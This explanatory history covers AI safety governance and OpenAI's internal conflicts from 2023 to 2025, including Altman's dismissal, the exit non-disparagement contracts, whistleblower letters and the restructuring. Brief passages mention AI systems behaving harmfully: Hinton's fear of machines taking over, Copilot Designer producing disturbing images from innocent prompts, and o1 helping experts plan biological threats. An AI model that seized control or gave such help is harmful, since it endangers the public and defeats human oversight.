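Politicians responded faster than the companies did. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in late May and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test such models.

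The best evidence that the warnings contributed to government action is that politicians quoted them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address in September. Sunak quoted it in October, in the speech that announced Britain's institute. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Britain had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before Hinton left Google, and the Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. The warnings probably had more effect on which dangers officials discussed than on whether they acted.

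The new institutes tested models by agreement with the developers and could not block a release. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

### Present harm or extinction

The first work cited in the pause letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that preceded Gebru's dismissal from Google. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major objected to the letter within days. They wrote that AI was already causing harm through the choices of particular companies, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. In their view, warnings about "powerful digital minds" treated the machines as responsible and distracted attention from the people who built them. They wanted laws that made companies document their training data and answer for the results.

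Critics also suspected that talk of extinction helped the developers, because a company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful that product is. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system for the most capable models, which smaller competitors might have struggled to satisfy. In June *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. These commercial interests are a good reason to distrust the executives' signatures, but they do not explain why Hinton and Bengio signed, since neither was selling a chatbot.

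The dispute was partly personal. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the Google walkout, said it was disappointing that Hinton had not spoken up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Others answered that present and future harms had many of the same remedies. Gebru and her co-authors themselves agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said societies could manage several risks at once. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, proposed three US policies to address both present and future harms. Outside audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers would help with both.

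The remedies do sometimes differ. A limit on training very large models would not have helped Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a much smaller face recognition system. An audit for racial bias would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators with limited money and staff have to choose between such measures, even if the campaigners support both.

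In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms, as critics claim. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. But people reading headlines don't have to choose between the two concerns, and the experiments did not measure how funders divide their grants or how legislators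 spend their time.

### What OpenAI's directors could do

OpenAI's founders had set up a nonprofit as a safeguard. It controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The company limited investors' profits and warned them that they might lose their whole investment. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they had no financial stake in the business. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive whenever it thought that would serve the mission.

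Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but had considerable power over the company. It had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a $92 billion return, according to planning documents from that time reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Court documents examined by GeekWire show that its first investment in 2019 came with an effective veto over mergers, payments to partners and changes to OpenAI's structure. The veto did not cover the choice of chief executive.

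By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

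### What the directors had heard

Much of what is known about Altman's dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever and Murati, two of Altman's most senior colleagues, had both taken their concerns to the board. This was an unusually direct internal channel, because only the board could overrule the chief executive.

Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer. In one section, he alleged "subtle retaliation" against her for criticising Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing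 email and did not include Altman, because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

McCauley agreed under oath with six reasons for the dismissal that a lawyer put to her, as Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, reports. Three concerned the safety board that reviewed OpenAI's models before release:

- Altman had said that this board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Toner asked for proof and found it had approved only one.
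- He had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He had said that OpenAI's lawyers thought a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review.

Murati supported the last of these accounts. She testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She made sure the model went through review anyway, according to The Verge (2026).

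McCauley's other reasons concerned the directors' ability to oversee the company. They had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had resisted adding an AI safety expert to the board, where the candidates included Hendrycks. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. The directors had also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, a fact he had not disclosed while serving as a supposedly independent director.

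The last reason grew out of *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner and two colleagues published in October 2023 about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. They argued that a promise is more convincing when whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it or by keeping it. One example was Anthropic, which had given up an early lead by holding back its chatbot Claude. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere.

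Altman complained that a director's criticism could do real damage while federal regulators were investigating the company. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner. Their objection is fair, since directors do not usually praise a competitor in public. But McCauley testified that Altman then falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. The directors saw this as an attempt to change the board's membership by deceiving it.

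Altman disputes this account. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he blamed "misunderstandings" at the trial and said he "was not trying to deceive the board".

### Five days in November

On 16 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the decision to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening, and she warned Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before they told Altman. In the public announcement, the directors said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

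Microsoft spent Saturday preparing a new subsidiary for Altman called Microsoft RAI Inc., after "responsible artificial intelligence". It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

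They also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Field (2026) notes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too. He had thought the staff would not "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal, and now feared it would destroy the company.

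On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott sent a "strong strong no" about another. OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return under a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

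### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody successfully challenged the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but the directors lost because the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave. The threat of resignations had helped Google employees restrain their managers in 2018, but at OpenAI it protected the chief executive from the directors who were meant to restrain him.

The staff had strong financial reasons to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, described that sale as effectively dead after the dismissal. Divided equally, Microsoft's $25 billion would have been more than $30 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Many may also have admired Altman or wanted their work to continue, and we cannot tell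 from the letter how much each motive mattered.

Microsoft made the threat believable. Without Microsoft, 750 people would have had to look for jobs separately or raise money for a new company, and they would have lost access to the computers they needed. Nadella testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse.

The directors made all this harder to resist by refusing to explain themselves. They gave the staff no example of what Altman had done. Nadella could not get clear reasons from them either, and called the episode "amateur city" (Courthouse News). Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. They had expected her to calm the staff. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The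 public did not learn that Murati had taken concerns to the board until March 2024, when Mike Isaac (2024) and his colleagues at the *New York Times* reported it.

Confidentiality, which is usually meant to protect insiders who report problems, kept the directors from using their best evidence to defend their decision. The two insiders who had supplied that evidence signed a letter against the directors.

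### Were the directors right?

Later testimony has strengthened the directors' case. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati and Sutskever, who had helped bring him back, repeated serious criticisms of him under oath. A part-time board depends on the chief executive for most of its information and cannot supervise someone it does not believe. The directors also had reason to act secretly, because Altman had suggested removing D'Angelo that April.

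These witnesses are not neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, and Musk's lawyers chose many of the published documents to support his case. Murati said her concerns were "completely management related", which makes it harder to describe the dismissal as a response to dangerous technology. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

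The case against the directors mostly concerns how they acted. Sutskever believed what Murati told him. It "didn't occur" to him to check it with the other people named in his memo, and he knew of no other director who had. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors gave Altman no chance to answer, did not secure Murati's public support and had no plan for keeping the staff. They also discussed a merger with a competitor the day after they fired Altman, which made it easier to question their motives.

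The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

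That last finding seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since half of her six reasons involved safety reviews. Both could be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews but did not think the models themselves were dangerous. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI did not publish the full findings. McCauley also doubted that Taylor, who helped oversee the investigation, was independent enough of Altman, although Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's independence.

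The directors had good grounds for losing confidence in Altman but had not done enough to make his removal last. An outside investigation before the dismissal would have given them evidence they could publish without relying on two frightened colleagues. But it would also have given Altman time to find out and organise against them, and it would not have changed the staff's financial interests or Microsoft's offer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and OpenAI finished converting into a more traditional for-profit company the following year, with Microsoft holding 27 percent (Fortune, 2025).

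## OpenAI departures and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

In the months after Altman's return, many of the OpenAI researchers who worried most about advanced AI resigned. Few explained why in public, partly because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing pay they had already earned.

### How the exit contract worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit units, which Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to the company's future profits. The units vested over time, so employees earned the right to keep them by staying for a set period. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary.

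OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could normally sell their units only in a tender offer, an occasional sale in which outside investors bought units at a fixed price. The company decided who could take part. In at least two of these sales, former staff could sell up to $2 million each and current staff up to $10 million.

A departing employee received a letter saying that anyone who wanted to keep vested units had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days. Companies often ask leavers to give up their right to sue, but they normally offer extra severance pay in exchange, while OpenAI offered only what people already had. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the main terms. The employee promised never to disparage OpenAI to anyone and to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all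 the damage OpenAI might suffer.

In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign the papers. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, which would have left him with units he could not sell.

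A non-disparagement agreement restricts much more than a non-disclosure agreement does. OpenAI's staff had already promised to protect its confidential information when they joined. The exit contract also covered opinions and public facts. A former employee who wrote that the tests in one of OpenAI's published safety reports looked inadequate would have revealed no secret and broken no law, but she might have broken the contract. If she stayed silent instead, she could not mention the contract as the reason, and readers might have taken her silence to mean she had no complaints.

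*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, including some who went on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. How much the agreements restrained them is uncertain. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had signed one and said in a comment on the post that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had assumed that reasonable criticism was allowed, and lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She thought people kept quiet mostly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power. For example, a company could stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on staff. But Barnes had sold her units in 2023, so she had less to lose than most by the time of the dispute.

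### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told the *New York Times* that he had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed.

Kokotajlo concluded from the exit papers and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units if he did not sign within 60 days. He and his wife decided that he should refuse. On LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that funders might compensate him, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85 percent of his family's net worth, including the units. The *New York Times* later valued the units at about $1.7 million.

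Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. His refusal to sign the exit agreement proved important because he had never promised to keep that agreement secret, so he could publicly confirm what he stood to lose by leaving without signing.

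### The documents and OpenAI's apology

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She reported that the agreement lasted for life and that even acknowledging its existence would break it. The next day Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

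Vox then published the documents. Kwon's signature was on a letter telling departing employees to sign or lose their units. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed and decide who could sell. Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But OpenAI was still issuing the restrictive papers in late April 2024, around the time Kwon said his team had spotted the problem.

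OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of the people who had already signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. A spokesperson told CNBC (2024) that the company was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language sooner.

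Some of OpenAI's release letters freed people from the clause outright, while others said only that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that he could now criticise the company but still could not reveal that he had ever been barred from doing so, and he had to ask for permission to disclose it.

OpenAI could also still have punished critics by keeping them out of tender offers. In June it promised to let former staff take part on equal terms, including those who had joined competitors, whom it had previously excluded. But CNBC (2024) reported that current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more units than investors would buy. Kokotajlo kept his units in the end.

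OpenAI had used the threat for about five years and dropped it within a week of the first article. The policy had also frightened current employees, since most of them would eventually leave, and a company that pays its staff in equity needs them to believe they own it.

### Superalignment and the missing computing power

The best-known departures were from the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led since OpenAI announced it in July 2023. Developers taught models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers. That method fails once a model's work is too complicated for people to judge, and the team was looking for a replacement. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI's total computing power was growing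 fast and the company could delay providing most of the 20 percent until the last year.

The team seems to have received much less. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI often refused the team's requests for computing power. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent in a 2026 article, with some of it on the company's oldest hardware.

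Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, a few days before Piper's article. Sutskever left politely. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved some of its members to other groups. Altman conceded that the company had more to do. In August he described the 20 percent as a commitment to safety work across the whole company. That version would be much easier to meet, because safety work can include routine product testing. OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept either version of the promise.

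Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by late August. Not all of them left in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that month, said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he wanted to do more of it himself. Leike had also gone to Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But he criticized OpenAI before he announced the new job, and the later figures on computing power support his criticism.

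### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI had dismissed another member of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April. In June, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

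OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. Months earlier, he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about preparing for AGI. He said he had removed the confidential parts first, and that when he asked what confidential information remained, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timetable it had already made public. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was why it had dismissed him rather than just warned him. He was about to receive equity worth nearly $1 million but refused to sign the exit papers that would have let him keep it.

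OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. It told the *New York Times* that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. Neither side has published the memo, the leaked document or the dismissal letter, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for raising concerns internally with the directors whose job was to supervise management. He might still have had no legal claim, because poor protection against spies is not necessarily illegal.

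### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, as TIME noted. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI and included the four who still worked there. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

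The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they have little duty to share. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, while many of the dangers were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
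- It should set up a verifiably anonymous way to report such concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It should let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had largely conceded the first of these. The dispute was over the last, which concerned public disclosure. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous process first. Until a company had such a process, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

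Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, agreed that whistleblower protection should exist but called this request "obviously crazy". He thought it gave safety staff "carte blanche" to publish secrets on their own judgement, and that some of these companies' secrets could be dangerous in themselves. He also expected it to backfire. Companies had let their researchers speculate in public about AI causing human extinction, as long as they kept confidential information private. If safety staff stopped doing so, he thought, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team and then became its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

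Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with his prediction. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay them. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, explained that the threat of publication was meant to push companies to build a proper channel so that nobody would need to publish. As an example of the gap, Hilton said that if OpenAI rushed the safety tests it had publicly promised to run, an employee who noticed could complain only to OpenAI.

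Achiam was right about the letter's wording, which would have left each employee to decide when other processes had failed, and nobody can take back a published method for making a pathogen. Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly. But Achiam's objection hardly applies to the other three principles, which OpenAI could have accepted without exposing any secrets. The objection would also be much weaker if a government agency could receive secrets in confidence and act on them, though in June 2024 no American agency clearly had that job for AI.

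OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It also pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline, but it did not adopt the four principles as a set.

The letter revealed nothing about any particular model, an omission discussed in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about and had signed because every company should offer the protection the letter sought. Kokotajlo did give the *New York Times* one checkable fact, that Microsoft had run the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India that was one of Tasha McCauley's reasons for dismissing Altman. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

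### The complaint to the SEC

A different group used securities law. In a letter dated 1 July, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint with the documents attached.

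The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". An agreement can therefore be unlawful even if the company never sues anyone under it. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy firm that the SEC fined in 2023 over its separation agreements.

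The whistleblowers said that OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule. According to them, the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said staff also had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for people whose tips lead to penalties.

OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. That might not have been a defence. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to change the wording of its agreement and contact people who had signed it. In January 2024 the SEC fined a J.P. Morgan company $18 million over agreements with clients.

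The complaint was well chosen because the evidence was in writing and the SEC did not need to judge whether AI was dangerous. Its narrow scope also limited what it could achieve, because the rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law. It would not have helped an engineer who told a reporter or another agency that a model was unsafe. A year later, the SEC had announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements.

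The complaint got the attention of Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned for whistleblowers for decades. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, all employee requests since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of SEC investigations. He also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company had not cut corners on safety.

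### William Saunders and the Senate hearing

On 17 September, four former insiders testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Helen Toner had helped dismiss Altman, Margaret Mitchell had been fired by Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, partly on the Superalignment team, and had resigned in February because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

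Saunders thought somebody might plausibly build AGI within three years. He told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that o1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, was the first model to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for such abilities but said it had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour.

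OpenAI's safety report on o1 supported the biological claim. The security claim rested on Saunders's word, but it was specific enough for an investigator with access to check, and it was consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint. Saunders asked Congress for a government contact who understood the technology, and for legal protection for reporting dangers as well as crimes. Congress passed no such law in 2024, but Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

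### Shane Jones and Suchir Balaji

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had complained to a consumer regulator in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He had tested it in his spare time and found that innocent prompts could produce disturbing pictures. "Car accident" produced images of sexualised women beside wrecked cars, and "pro-choice" produced demons and monsters. Other prompts produced teenagers with assault rifles.

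Jones first reported a weakness in DALL-E 3 internally at Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did. OpenAI said the technique he had found did not bypass its safety systems. He wrote to members of Congress in January, and later to Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and to Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop listing it as suitable for everyone in Google's app store.

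The age rating gave the FTC a possible reason to act, because the agency polices misleading claims to consumers much as the SEC polices those to investors. Within days of CNBC's report on the letter, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including "pro-choice". Blocking individual phrases is a shallow fix, and the FTC announced no case. But reporters could check Jones's claims by typing the same words and seeing the same pictures, while Saunders and Aschenbrenner had no way to offer such proof.

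Suchir Balaji also relied on material that anyone could check. He worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the internet text used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024 and told the *New York Times* in October that he believed the company had broken copyright law. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said.

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts weigh four factors to decide what qualifies, including whether the copy harms the market for the original. In an essay on his website, Balaji argued that ChatGPT failed this test because it competed with the sources it had learned from. He cited a study that found visits to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had fallen by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available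 data in ways that fair use protected.

Balaji was not a lawyer, and a fall in visits to one site does not establish infringement. His essay used published research, not confidential files. If he had left a year earlier and signed the exit papers OpenAI used then, he might still have been unable to publish it. He died in November 2024, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play.

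## Watchdog groups and OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 crisis, a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's business, at least formally. In December 2024, its directors proposed giving up most of that control. OpenAI could change its exit contracts on its own, but changing the nonprofit's role was harder because state officials can go to court to protect a charity's purpose. The plan therefore gave outsiders a better chance to intervene than before.

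### What OpenAI wanted to change

Since 2019, OpenAI's business had been a subsidiary of its nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of any duty to make a profit. Any profit above the cap on investors' returns belonged to the nonprofit.

Under the December plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The PBC would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stated purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. Only large shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the purpose, and they have little reason to do so.

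OpenAI said it needed the restructuring to raise money. Its lawyers made the case in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter that the publication Obsolete obtained. GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its profit units were so unusual, and those who invested had made their money conditional on a new structure. If OpenAI fell behind, the lawyers argued, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

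This is a serious argument, since a charity gains little from controlling a company that has lost to its competitors. But it is a better argument for simplifying the company's shares than for removing the nonprofit's control.

### The people who tried to stop it

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most power over the plan. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and later hired an investment bank to examine the deal.

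Everyone else had to persuade these officials or a judge. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying the nonprofit he had helped found and fund. Encode (2024), formerly Encode Justice, filed a brief supporting his request for an order blocking the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but did not grant the order.

Twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, sought to file a brief in the case on 11 April 2025. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the mission that had attracted them. In a separate declaration, Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov called OpenAI's charter, its published list of principles, a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealists.

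Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he stood to lose money if Musk won. He told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. OpenAI nevertheless quoted it to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure had been good.

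The most detailed legal argument came in an open letter to the two attorneys general from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit staff and former OpenAI employees. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former employees as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that OpenAI's founding documents commit it to making AGI benefit humanity, rather than to building AGI itself, so the directors had to show that giving up control would serve that purpose. The signatories thought no amount of money for charity could serve it better than control of a leading AI company.

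They also cited Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony that nonprofit control, capped profits, an independent board and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI kept OpenAI focused on its mission. In the letter, they asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that more than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations also pressed Bonta to act.

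### The reversal in May and the settlement in October

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A week later Not For Private Gain explained why this might mean little. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, but those directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The campaigners asked OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that the mission takes priority.

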